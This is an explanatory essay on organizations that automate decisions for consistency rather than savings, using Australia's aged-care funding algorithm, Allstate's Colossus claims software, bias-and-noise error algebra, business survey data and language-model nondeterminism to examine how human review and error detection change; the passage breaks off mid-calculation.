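# When organizations adopt AI for consistency rather than savings, and what that means for oversight

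## Consistency, accuracy and human review: the terms and the argument

Before 1 November 2025, two older Australians with much the same needs could get quite different amounts of government-funded help at home because different assessors had judged their cases. An assessor still visits or telephones and works through a long questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool, but an algorithm now turns the answers into a funding level. The same answers always produce the same level, and the assessor is not allowed to change it.

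The government gave uniformity as its reason. Greg Pugh, a senior official at the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, told a Senate inquiry that the old system's "high degree of discretion" had often left people with similar clinical needs with "vastly different outcomes", depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Discretion is a person's authority to decide a case on its particulars instead of by a fixed rule or score. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Pugh added that roughly 20 to 25% of the home-care packages assessors approved were at level four, the highest, but that the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions.

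Many organizations that adopt AI or other automation say they want decisions that are more uniform, more exact or easier to check afterwards, and they mention savings second or not at all. Their reason for automating may affect oversight. A company that automates to save money knows it has put quality at some risk and so has a motive to monitor the results, while one that automates to improve quality may feel it has already dealt with the problem.

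*Aged care single assessment system*, from Australia's national audit office (ANAO), describes the Australian tool as a "rules-based algorithm", which is not AI in today's sense. The worry about checking doesn't depend on the technology, though, and its logic is easier to see with a plain rule.

Uniformity may also not have been the real reason. An organization's stated motive, the reason it gives for adopting a system, can differ from its actual one. Pugh himself complained that the old system had given some people more than they needed, and pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds. HelloCare (2026) reported that Peter Willcocks, a consumer representative on the government's advisory panel for the tool, argued that the tool's purpose was to reduce spending. The government could have wanted both uniformity and lower spending.

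The terms need care because a question about correctness can be answered in large part with claims about consistency. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), which the department released under freedom-of-information law, include prepared answers to questions that assessors might raise. One question was how anybody would know that the algorithm would apply the correct outcome, now that assessors could no longer use their clinical judgment. The prepared answer was that the algorithm drew on data from over 22,000 assessments and allowed the department to allocate funding consistently according to clinical need, that assessors would give it good information, and that the department would monitor and update it.

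### Consistency and reliability

Consistency means treating like cases alike, regardless of who or what decides, or when. This definition depends on which cases count as alike. Australian assessors can type notes into free-text fields, but officials told the Senate inquiry that the algorithm does not use them. Two applicants with identical scored answers therefore count as like cases, even if the notes about them differ greatly. Someone who thinks the notes matter will object that the tool treats unlike cases alike, and promising consistency does not answer that objection.

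Reliability is narrower than consistency. A reliable system gives the same answer each time it gets the same case, but it can still be inconsistent across similar cases. For example, a customer-service program might always handle "cancel my subscription" correctly and always mishandle "end my plan". The program is reliable because each request always gets the same result, but it is inconsistent because it treats two customers who want the same thing differently.

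The wording of that example comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which uses "reliability" in a much wider sense, covering repeatable behaviour, stable performance when conditions change, well-judged confidence, and limited harm when something fails. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, adopts the same four properties and adds recoverability and governability for some systems. Both papers use "consistency" for roughly what a psychologist designing a test would call reliability. The narrow sense of "reliability" is older and more useful for separating a consistent answer from a correct one.

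An AI agent can be perfectly consistent and always wrong under the score that Rabanser and colleagues use for repeatable outcomes. They run the agent on the same task several times, record the share of successes, *p*, and calculate the task's score as (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds every time (*p* = 1) scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that fails every time (*p* = 0) also scores 1. This is not a defect, since the score is meant to capture only repeatability.

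Taylor Fry, the firm that reviewed trial data for the Australian tool, made the same distinction in its report to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. It defined reliability as the extent to which an instrument gives the same results each time, in the same setting with the same type of subjects, and validity as the extent to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. Engineers also make this distinction. Fixing a software tool's version, inputs and configuration makes its outputs repeatable, but *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) notes that "repeatability is not validation".

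### Accuracy and precision

Accuracy is how close answers are to the truth or to the right decision. Precision is how finely and repeatably someone measures a quantity. In the official vocabulary of measurement science, maintained by a joint committee (JCGM), *2.13 measurement accuracy* ties accuracy to agreement with a true value, while *2.15 measurement precision* ties precision to agreement among repeated measurements of the same or similar objects, with no mention of truth. According to the latter entry, people sometimes "erroneously" use the word to mean accuracy.

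A bathroom scale is precise but inaccurate if it displays weight in ten-gram steps and shows the same figure each time the same person steps on it, but that figure is two kilos too high. A measurement can also be fine without being repeatable. A stopwatch may display hundredths of a second, but the timing of the thumb on the button varies by far more than that, so the extra digits add no information.

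When people call a set of measurements accurate, they often mean both that the average is close to the truth and that the individual results are close together. The standard-setting body ISO uses this combined sense in the title of its standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023). In this sense, a set of measurements can be inaccurate in two separate ways, and psychologists have names for both.

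### Noise, bias and the error equation

Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote the book *Noise* with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, described an example to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. Underwriters at an insurance company each gave figures for the same cases. Executives had expected the figures to vary by about 10%, but they varied by about 55%. Kahneman calls this exercise a noise audit. It measures only how far the underwriters differ from each other, so nobody needs to know the correct figure.

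Bias is the error that remains once the variation has averaged out. NPL India, a national measurement laboratory, defines an instrument's bias as the average of repeated readings minus a reference value, so it can't be computed without a reference. Kahneman also uses the word for the mental mechanisms that push a person's judgment in one direction, and in everyday speech it means prejudice. Prejudice can cause statistical bias, as can other things, such as a typing error in a formula.

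The two quantities fit together in a short piece of algebra. Take one applicant for home care and let *t* be the right number of hours of help. Many assessors judge the case. Let *x* be any one assessor's answer and *m* the average of all the answers. Each assessor's error splits into two parts:

*x* − *t* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Now square both sides and average over the assessors. Squaring produces a cross term, 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*), but it averages out to zero: *m* − *t* is the same for everyone, and deviations from an average always sum to zero. This leaves

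mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is *m* − *t* and noise is the standard deviation of the answers, the usual measure of spread. Kahneman told Nesterak that the equation was "completely trivial" and yet "extremely important", because the two kinds of error enter it on equal terms.

Suppose the right answer is 100 hours a year. If half the assessors say 80 and half say 120, their average is right, with a spread of 20. A machine that always gives 110 has no spread and a bias of 10. Here are those two cases with two others.

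| Who decides | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors who are right on average | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| Machine that is always 10 hours off | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Machine that is always 25 hours off | 25 | 0 | 625 |
| Assessors who also lean one way | 15 | 20 | 625 |

The machine that is always 10 hours off never gets a case right, yet its mean squared error is only a quarter of the unbiased assessors'. This is a strong argument for replacing people with a rule. But the machine that is always 25 hours off is just as consistent, and its error is more than half again as large as the assessors'. The machine and the assessors do equally well when its bias is 20 hours, the size of the spread it removed, and its consistency doesn't show whether its bias is above or below that point.

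If individual assessors' answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, about 38% of them would still be closer to the truth than the better machine's answer, and about 79% would be closer than the worse machine's.

The last row of the table matters because real assessors are seldom right on average. If a machine reproduces the average answer of the assessors whose bias is 15, it keeps the bias but removes the noise, and the error falls from 625 to 225. A newly written rule would have its own bias, which may be smaller or larger. Replacing judgment with a fixed rule reliably reduces noise, but its effect on bias has to be checked separately.

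The equation squares errors, so one error of 40 hours counts as much as sixteen errors of 10, and an hour too many counts the same as an hour too few. A government department and a frail applicant may not agree with that weighting. Averaging over different kinds of case can also hide bias. If a rule gives people who live alone 10 hours too many and an equal number of couples 10 hours too few, its average error is zero although every award is wrong. The sound procedure is to work out the bias for each kind of case, square it, and then take the average.

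A systematic error is one that a system repeats in every case of a certain kind. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) describes an especially clear example from the Targeted Compliance Framework, which Australia uses to enforce the obligations of jobseekers on welfare. Parliament changed the law, but the automated system stayed the same and kept applying the old rule as consistently as before.

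Nobody seems to know where the home-care tool belongs in the table. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* notes that no studies show how well the tool's integrated assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare, and warns that its funding levels may be systematically lower than experts would set. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the tool and reported on 26 October 2026, but did not test whether its clinical results were correct, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The zero in the noise column is also doubtful, because assessors enter the answers and two of them may describe the same person differently. Pugh conceded that the tool is "only as strong as the information entered into it".

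### Auditability

Auditability means that a decision leaves a record others can use to check how it was reached. It is somewhat related to consistency, because an AI agent that takes a different sequence of steps each time is harder to audit for compliance, as Rabanser and colleagues observe. But neither property guarantees the other. For example, a panel of judges who write full reasons but constantly disagree is auditable but inconsistent.

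The home-care tool is close to the reverse. In an internal email from October 2025, an official wrote that independent experts could scrutinize the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official acknowledged in the same email that the published rules spelled out only two of the algorithm's three layers and left out the regression equations in the last one. The Ombudsman later said that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The department published further information on 6 October 2026. EconoTimes reports that the Ombudsman welcomed it but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce an assessment result.

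Even a complete record would not show whether the decision was right. An auditor could use it to confirm that the department applied its rule, but the rule itself might be wrong. A signature has the same limit. As Tan points out, a record that a person accepted something does not by itself establish that it is correct.

### The forms of human review

The phrase "human oversight" is too loose to argue about. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when necessary to reduce its risks. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of the system's behavior over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. To tell whether anyone is checking, it helps to be more specific and separate five things people do, because an organization can drop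 one while keeping or strengthening another.

Case review means that a person checks an individual output before or soon after it takes effect. The Australian system keeps a version of this. Julia Atkinson, another official at the department, told the senators that assessors provide "a point of check and balance". By her account, they confirm that the answers were entered into the tool properly and describe the person accurately. They do not check whether the resulting level of funding makes sense.

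For that they would need the power to override the system, which means replacing its output with another decision. Lauren Liao, writing for an Australian guide to aged care, reports that early departmental guidance promised assessors this power and that the department removed it before the tool went live. Assessors can still override the result to recommend certain short-term programs or residential care, but they must accept it for ongoing home support. The department also planned to monitor use of the override button and correct assessors who pressed it outside the permitted cases. The Ombudsman has since recommended a law that would let assessment staff substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The government has offered a narrower review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027.

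Overrides are also useful because each one points to a possible error. Officials could not tell the inquiry how many times assessors had challenged the algorithm's result.

In a sample audit, reviewers judge a set of past decisions again to estimate how many were wrong. Unlike a noise audit, this needs an independent reference, meaning a source of the right answer that does not share the system's data, rules or errors. For home care, several clinicians might reassess a few hundred people without seeing what the algorithm had awarded. Rerunning the algorithm on the same questionnaires would not show how many decisions were wrong, even if it gave the same result every time.

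An appeal starts with the person affected. An older Australian who disagrees with a classification has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests for internal review under the new law. It had finished 181 and changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13%. The tool's error rate could be higher or lower than that, because people who suspect a mistake are more likely to appeal, while people who are unwell or don't know what their neighbour received may never do so.

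The last form is outcome monitoring, which can mean tracking the outputs, such as how many applicants are placed at each funding level, or tracking what happens to people afterwards, such as whether those on a low level end up in hospital. Only the second can reveal that the levels themselves are wrong. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessors that it would "monitor algorithm outcomes", which could mean either.

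### The argument

Using these terms, we can state the worry about systems that organizations adopt for consistency as an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Consistency is often a real motive for adopting a system.
2. Systems adopted for consistency get less human review.
3. The errors of a consistent system are systematic and do not show up as disagreement.
4. So such errors last longer before anyone notices them.

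The claim about motive is that some organizations would have adopted the system to get uniform, exact or well-documented decisions, and that this aim shaped how they set it up. Money may also have played a part. The main objection is that consistency is just more respectable to announce than a budget cut.

The claim about review could be true for any of three reasons. First, the organization may have bought the system to remove discretion, in which case an override looks like the old problem returning. Second, people may watch a dependable machine less closely than its risk of failure warrants, which researchers call complacency. This would happen with any system that seldom visibly fails, whatever the motive for buying it. Third, the organization may assume that a system bought to make good decisions is making them, and so see no need to measure their quality. These reasons call for different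 remedies, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. One objection applies to all three: an organization that cares enough about quality to buy a system for it may also be the most careful to measure it.

Consistent decisions can still be wrong, and their consistency can make the error harder to notice. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* illustrates this with teams of friends who shoot at targets. One team's shots cluster tightly on the bull's-eye, while another's cluster just as tightly off to one side, perhaps because the rifle's sight is bent. Seen from the back of the targets, where the holes show but the bull's-eye does not, these two teams look the same, although it is still clear which teams scatter their shots. Most organizations are in a similar position most of the time, able to see whether their decisions vary but not whether they are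 correct. When two assessors disagree about a case, at least one of them must be wrong, which is a reason to look again, but that prompt disappears when one machine decides every case. The objection is that a repeated error forms a pattern, which is easier to find and fix than a thousand unrelated mistakes.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the missing review would have caught the errors. If human checkers would have approved the same wrong answers, removing them lets no more errors through. The effect therefore depends largely on which form of review an organization gives up. Losing the only comparison with an independent reference may matter far more than losing a hurried second look at each case.

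No known study compares how much human review AI systems receive depending on why organizations adopted them. There is direct evidence for parts of the argument, such as how people behave when they monitor dependable machines, but the link from motive to review is for now an inference.

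## How often quality rather than cost is the motive

The largest body of evidence on why businesses adopt AI comes from the Annual Business Survey, which the U.S. Census Bureau runs with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The 2019 round sampled more than 300,000 businesses with at least one paid employee, according to *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson et al., 2022). Businesses reported whether they had used AI, robotics, specialized software, dedicated equipment or cloud computing between 2016 and 2018. For each technology they had used, they selected all the reasons that applied from a list of six.

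An estimated 141,159 companies had used AI. Their answers appear in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Motivation for artificial intelligence technology adoption and utilization*:

| Reason for adopting or using AI, 2016–18 | Share of AI-using companies |
|---|---|
| Improve quality or reliability of processes or methods | 49.4% |
| Upgrade outdated processes or methods | 37.1% |
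| Automate tasks performed by labor | 27.6% |
| Expand the range of goods or services | 23.9% |
| Some other reason | 18.2% |
| Adopt standards and accreditation | 11.8% |

The shares add up to 168%, which means many companies ticked more than one reason. Process quality was the most common reason, and slightly less than half of the companies ticked it.

At least 21.8% of AI-using companies, or roughly 31,000, named quality as a reason but not automating labor. The table doesn't show which reasons companies chose together, but 49.4% named quality and 27.6% named automating labor. The minimum assumes that every company that named automating labor also named quality.

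The gap between the two reasons was wider in finance and insurance (56.0% against 28.8%) and in health care and social assistance (54.5% against 24.8%). Health care and social assistance companies also named standards and accreditation nearly twice as often as AI users in general. The survey covers only businesses, so it excludes public bodies such as the Australian department that runs the home-care tool.

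Counting companies gives a ten-person firm as much weight as a bank with 50,000 employees, which matters because large firms were much more likely to use AI. Only 3.2% of firms used it in those years, but they employed 12.6% of workers. When Acemoglu and colleagues weighted the answers by employment, the share of AI users naming automation doubled to 55%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* puts that share at 54% and reports that the share naming process quality ranged from 68% to 80% across the five technologies. Quality was still the more common motive, but because 68% and 54% add up to 122%, firms with at least 22% of the workers at AI-using companies must have named both.

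For 2020 to 2022, process quality or reliability was again the top reason for adopting AI, at 45.8%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau’s 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption*. It was also the top reason for adopting cloud computing (51.8%) and specialized software (49.8%). For robotics, 50.8% of businesses named automating labor, 43.6% the quality of processes and 41.8% the quality of goods or services, though the differences were not statistically significant. Employers evidently do name automation as a reason when they buy a machine that obviously does a worker's job.

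### What "quality or reliability" covers

These figures don't show how many businesses adopted AI to treat similar cases the same way. A hospital that wants to catch more tumors, a factory that wants fewer breakdowns and an insurer that wants its adjusters to agree with each other could all tick "quality or reliability of processes". Only the insurer wants consistency. The option for adopting standards comes closer, but a company might tick it because a customer demands a certificate.

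The list also has no option for saving money. The closest is automating labor, but a company may automate because it can't find workers, and one that wants to save money may cut material waste instead. Better quality often saves money too, since fewer mistakes mean fewer refunds and lawsuits.

Survey respondents may also prefer to give reasons that sound good. The U.S. Census Bureau warns that businesses may be reluctant to report job cuts even in a confidential survey, and the same reluctance could affect the motives they report. The size of this effect is hard to judge, because many large firms did select automation as a motive and some organizations announce savings openly, as the Australian government did with Robodebt, its automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments.

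These surveys are also getting old. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function by the winter of 2025–26, so most of today's users probably started after the 2019 survey.

In a newer survey, executives rated efficiency as the strongest motive for investing in AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 executives, most of them chief financial officers, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Those whose firms had invested in AI rated each possible motive from 0 (not a motive) to 4 (extremely important). Production efficiency averaged 2.9, and labor productivity and better decision-making and management each averaged 2.7. Reducing labor costs averaged 2.0, or 2.3 at firms with at least 500 employees,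 and reducing other costs averaged 1.8.

Baslandze and colleagues conclude that firms invest in AI mainly to raise productivity, not to cut costs or staff. These aims are hard to separate, because a firm that produces the same amount with fewer hours of work has also cut its labor cost per unit. Their list of aims had no item for the quality or reliability of processes. The closest was better decision-making, but decisions can become faster or better informed without becoming more consistent.

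The Census Bureau's survey left out cost and the newer survey left out process quality, so neither lets respondents weigh the two against each other. The surveys show only that many businesses, including many that did not mention replacing labor, say they adopted AI to improve their processes.

### Whether the stated motives predicted results

One way to check stated motives is to compare them with later results. Highfill and Samuels did this in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper for the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles the national accounts. They matched the reasons AI users gave in the 2019 survey, industry by industry, with later data on output, inputs and productivity. If motives predict results, labor should have contributed less to growth in industries where many AI users wanted to automate it.

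It did not by a statistically significant amount, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. Those industries did use more capital and buy fewer services from other firms. The clearest link was that productivity grew relatively faster in industries where AI users had more often wanted to expand their range of goods or services. Industries that stressed quality or upgrading also showed some significant changes, but Highfill and Samuels could not clearly connect them to the motive. They also found that AI use went with more intensive use of research and development, and suggest that firms may still be planning changes that do not yet appear in the data.

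The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that motives were "sometimes realized", often with no clear link to outcomes, and attributes the uncertainty partly to coarse data. Only 3.2% of firms used AI, so an industry's totals mostly describe firms that did not use it. Output, inputs and productivity also don't measure consistency. If every insurer began paying the same amount for identical claims while total payouts stayed the same, these figures would hardly change.

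The result gives little reason to think that companies were insincere about quality. Companies had no obvious reason to pretend that they wanted to automate labor, and that motive didn't have the expected effect either.

### Allstate and Colossus

A single company's records can reveal more about motive than a survey, and Allstate, one of the largest car insurers in the United States, left unusually many. In the mid-1990s it began using Colossus, a program that helps put a price on pain and suffering after an accident. The multistate agreement attached to the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) describes how it works. An adjuster enters details of the injury, treatment and prognosis. The program applies about 10,000 rules to assign the injury severity points, then uses a curve to convert the points into a range of dollar amounts. The adjuster enters medical bills, lost wages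 and any share of the blame by hand. A senior employee, the evaluation consultant, then works with the adjuster to set a range for the whole claim, and the adjuster negotiates within it.

The argument for such a program is that two people with the same whiplash and prospects shouldn't receive very different sums because one got a generous adjuster. Ed Charlton, a vice president at Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), which sold Colossus, said the program could "increase consistency and reduce subjectivity", according to CLM, an association for claims professionals. Allstate spoke of greater "objectivity and efficiency".

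Claimants and their lawyers suspected that the real aim was to pay less. In March 2009 regulators from Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York opened a joint examination of Allstate's claims handling. Their examiners reviewed more than a million pages of documents and data on nearly two million claims, and interviewed over forty current and former claims employees. In 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million and change some of its practices, without admitting wrongdoing. The money went to the states rather than to claimants, mainly to train examiners in how insurers use claims software.

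The regulators did not object to uniformity. Steven Nachman, a deputy superintendent at New York's insurance department, told CLM that insurers have "every right to attempt to bring consistency and uniformity" to their claims. He told PropertyCasualty360, a trade publication, that there was nothing wrong with the software as a concept, but "you just have to do it right".

Allstate failed to tune Colossus uniformly, Insurance Journal reported. Tuning kept the system up to date by adjusting the curve to recent settlements, separately for each of 119 regions. According to Nachman, regional managers had too much discretion over tuning, and some left out important data such as jury verdicts. Allstate had reduced adjusters' discretion over single claims but left managers discretion over the curve, where one choice affects every later claim in a region. The regulators asked for stronger management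 oversight, though they found no evidence of impropriety in any particular tuning.

The regulators also reported no "institutional issues" of underpayment. That finding is weaker than the scale of the examination suggests, because they decided that the planned third phase, a review of individual claim files, was unnecessary. The agreement therefore makes no finding about whether Allstate paid any particular claim correctly.

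Mark Romano was Allstate's in-house expert on Colossus before he joined the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. In *Low Ball*, Romano and Hunter (2012) accept that consistency is a legitimate goal but argue that insurers bought the program to pay less on claims. They quote documents from a class action against CSC and many insurers. In one, CSC advised its consultants that it might be wise to replace the word "savings" with "a more vague term such as 'consistency' or 'benefit'". In a 2005 internal email, someone at CSC doubted that clients had spent millions on Colossus "just to get consistent". The program's previous owner had projected that Allstate would save about $308 million, and a 1997 Allstate memo described lower claims costs as the main goal of the company's evaluation process. According to another Allstate memo, the program was tuned to about 20% below what the company's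 regional offices had been paying on average.

Romano and Hunter are advocates who chose their excerpts to make a case, and what CSC's staff said about selling Colossus is only indirect evidence of what Allstate wanted. But the regulators' account is consistent with part of their charge. Allstate redesigned its claims handling in 1993 and 1994 because its payouts were rising faster than inflation and other insurers' payouts. It began evaluating Colossus at the same time, although the agreement describes this as a separate effort.

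A tuning that starts out too low can also be hard to detect later. The check that Allstate agreed to use is the payment rate:

payment rate = total paid on claims ÷ total that Colossus recommended

The target payment rate is 1.00, and Allstate generally adjusts the curve if the rate falls below 0.98 or rises above 1.02. Suppose adjusters used to settle a certain injury for $10,000 and the company sets Colossus to recommend $8,000. The payment rate based on the old settlements is 10,000 ÷ 8,000 = 1.25, a clear warning. But if adjusters then follow the program and settle for $8,000, the rate at the next check is 8,000 ÷ 8,000 = 1.00, and the program looks perfectly tuned. The settlements are no longer an independent reference, because the program helped produce them. The Consumer Federation of America (2014) made a similar complaint to regulators, writing that tuning is cumulative and that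 only a fresh start would remove the effect of past problems.

Adjusters do not always follow the program, which limits this effect. In a paper that Romano and Hunter quote, a competing vendor said that Colossus initially saved about 20%, but that the savings later shrank to between 1% and 7% because adjusters learned which answers produced the figure they wanted. The vendor was promoting its own product, so its numbers deserve some suspicion. If the account is right, though, the adjusters reduced consistency as well as savings, because a claimant's offer again depended on who entered the answers.

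Allstate most likely wanted lower payouts, and valued uniformity both as a way to get them and for its own sake. A company can sincerely dislike arbitrary differences between adjusters and still standardize payouts at a level that suits its shareholders.

### Two buyers of the same software

Suppose two cities each give grants to residents who can't pay their heating bills. Each approves 10,000 applications a year. The average grant is $500, but similar applicants receive anything from $400 to $600 depending on the caseworker. Both cities buy the same program, which proposes an amount for each applicant and estimates the chance that the amount is wrong. One city wants to save money and the other wants people with the same needs to receive the same grant, but both tell the newspapers that their motive is fairness.

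The first thing to check is the average grant. The even-handed city can set the program to pay everyone in the same position $500, which removes the variation without changing the budget. Paying $400 would be just as uniform and would save $1 million a year. Consistency is no reason to choose the lower figure, so if the average falls when the program is introduced, the city needs another explanation. Caseworkers may have been too generous, but then the city should be able to produce good evidence of that. By this test, the memo about tuning Colossus 20% low is strong evidence that consistency was not Allstate's only motive.

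Staffing is a weaker clue. A city that adopts AI to save money has to cut either caseworkers or grants. A city that adopts it for consistency could keep all its caseworkers and have them collect better information, but it might also let some go once the program has taken over their work, and welcome the savings. The original budget request is more informative than the later headcount. A city that would have bought the program even at a net cost must have wanted something besides savings.

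The cities would also measure different things. The thrifty city needs to know its cost per application and its total spending. The even-handed city can't tell whether the program helped unless it knows how far its caseworkers disagreed before the purchase, which a noise audit could measure. Afterwards it would have two caseworkers enter the same household separately and check whether the grants match. Allstate's uneven tuning casts some doubt on its stated motive, because a company that was closely tracking consistency should have noticed that its regions were following different procedures. But it may have wanted consistency and managed it badly.

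The cities also differ, less obviously, in how they use human review. Suppose a caseworker's review costs $40 and catches half of the program's errors, and an error costs the city $400 on average. If the program has a 5% chance of being wrong about an application, a review saves the thrifty city 0.05 × 0.5 × $400 = $10 on average, so it skips the review. It sends an application to a caseworker only when the chance of error is above 20%, when the saving exceeds the review's $40 cost. It also has little financial reason to look for people it has underpaid, since they cost it nothing unless they complain.

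The even-handed city may skip the same review for a different reason. Caseworkers who can change the grants may bring back the differences that the city bought the program to remove. Suppose the cost of a review falls to $4. The thrifty city's threshold drops from 20% to 2%, and it starts reviewing many more applications, but the even-handed city has no new reason to do so. An organization that still refuses review when it is nearly free probably has a reason other than expense.

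Where people can override the program, the rules for raising and lowering its figure should match. The even-handed city would want the same approval for a grant $50 above the program's figure as for one $50 below it, while the thrifty city would worry mostly about the higher one. Romano and Hunter quote notes on another insurer, Motorist Mutual, whose staff needed a supervisor's approval to settle above the Colossus range. The notes include no such rule for settling below it. Even the procedure in Allstate's agreement with the regulators is slightly lopsided, because its goal is to have no more than half of settlements above the program's recommendation, with no limit on how many fall below.

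Bonuses can also indicate a company's motive. The agreement forbids Allstate to reward adjusters or evaluation consultants for settling above or below the Colossus figure, which would suit a company that cares about consistency. Romano and Hunter object that the ban doesn't cover these employees' superiors, and Romano writes that his own pay at Allstate depended partly on the average cost of claims.

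None of these tests is decisive alone. A city might measure disagreement among its caseworkers only because it fears a lawsuit, and the tests will give mixed results for a city that has more than one motive. Most of the evidence is in budget requests, override rules and bonus plans that outsiders rarely see. Many of the Colossus documents, for example, became public only because claimants sued.

An organization could also pass every test and still allow very little human review. The even-handed city might keep its average grant unchanged, measure how much its caseworkers disagree every year, and pay no bonuses for savings, but forbid caseworkers to change any grant because it sincerely believes their judgment was the problem.

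## Reliability: whether AI gives the same answer to the same case

A city that forbids its caseworkers to change any grant relies on the program to treat people alike. If the program is a fixed rule, like the Australian home-care algorithm, identical applications will at least get identical grants. But many newer systems use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can approve an application in the morning and refuse the same one in the afternoon.

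### Four kinds of sameness

Suppose a retired bus driver applies for a heating grant. A city that bought its program for consistency would expect the same decision

- if it ran the application twice,
- if the bus driver described the same situation in other words,
- after the supplier updated the model, and
- for a neighbor who is in the same position in every way that matters.

The city wants consistency, which it can test by comparing the bus driver with the neighbor. Running the application twice tests only reliability in the narrow sense of whether the AI gives the same answer to the same case.

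A fixed rule gives the same result on every rerun. It usually works from numbers and ticked boxes, so phrasing hardly matters, and it changes only when somebody edits it. This can be a drawback, as when Australia's jobseeker system kept applying the old law. A frozen classifier, a statistical model that isn't retrained while in use, is nearly as steady. It gives each application a score and compares the score with a cutoff. Rules and classifiers can still treat similar cases differently. With a cutoff of 0.50, a bus driver who scores 0.499 gets nothing and a neighbor who scores 0.501 gets the grant, every time the city runs their applications.

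### Why a language model's answers vary

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random, favoring the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how temperature affects models' responses to harmful requests they should refuse. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, flipped between refusing and complying at a rate of 23.6% at temperature 1 and 5.1% at temperature 0.

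At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the rate should be zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding the 0.1.

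The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and it divides up the arithmetic differently depending on the batch's size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, two parts of the chip share the work and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If it arrives with three others, one part of the chip adds all four numbers in sequence. The two totals can differ in their last digits. The numbers behind the bus driver's decision can therefore depend slightly on what other customers send at the same moment.

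These differences usually don't change the output. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), they have a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. But when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that choice. Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

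That difference is harmless, but others are not. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave the leading models of the time 500 questions based on real cases. Even at temperature 0, the models sometimes changed their answer about which party should win. Buyers can't always choose temperature 0 either, because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, don't let users set the temperature.

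### What it costs to remove the variation

A server can make repeated answers identical by adding numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, but this slows it down. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out the same. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the fix and 42 after tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used server program, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The slowdown can also affect other customers. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), the server's total output fell by 56% when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer.

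Newer methods slow the system down less. CoRun keeps most of the ordinary, faster arithmetic and pads batches to a fixed size while the model writes its answer. Zhao and colleagues report that it handled 15 to 324% more work than the earlier fix. *EigenAI* (2026), in which developers describe their own system, reports about 1.8% extra delay.

A "deterministic" mode may still not give exact repeats. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four such configurations of two common server programs. Three of the four produced identical numbers in every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but none did with Gemma 3 4B, another small model. The test was strict because it compared the models' internal scores bit by bit, and a mismatch there need not change the answer. But even a perfect result would hold only for one setup. Zhao and colleagues, for example, do not promise that CoRun's answers will stay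 the same on different hardware or with new versions of the underlying software.

### How many decisions would change

Suppose a model has a usual yes-or-no answer to each case and gives it 97% of the time. Two runs agree if both give the usual answer or both give the unusual one:

0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418

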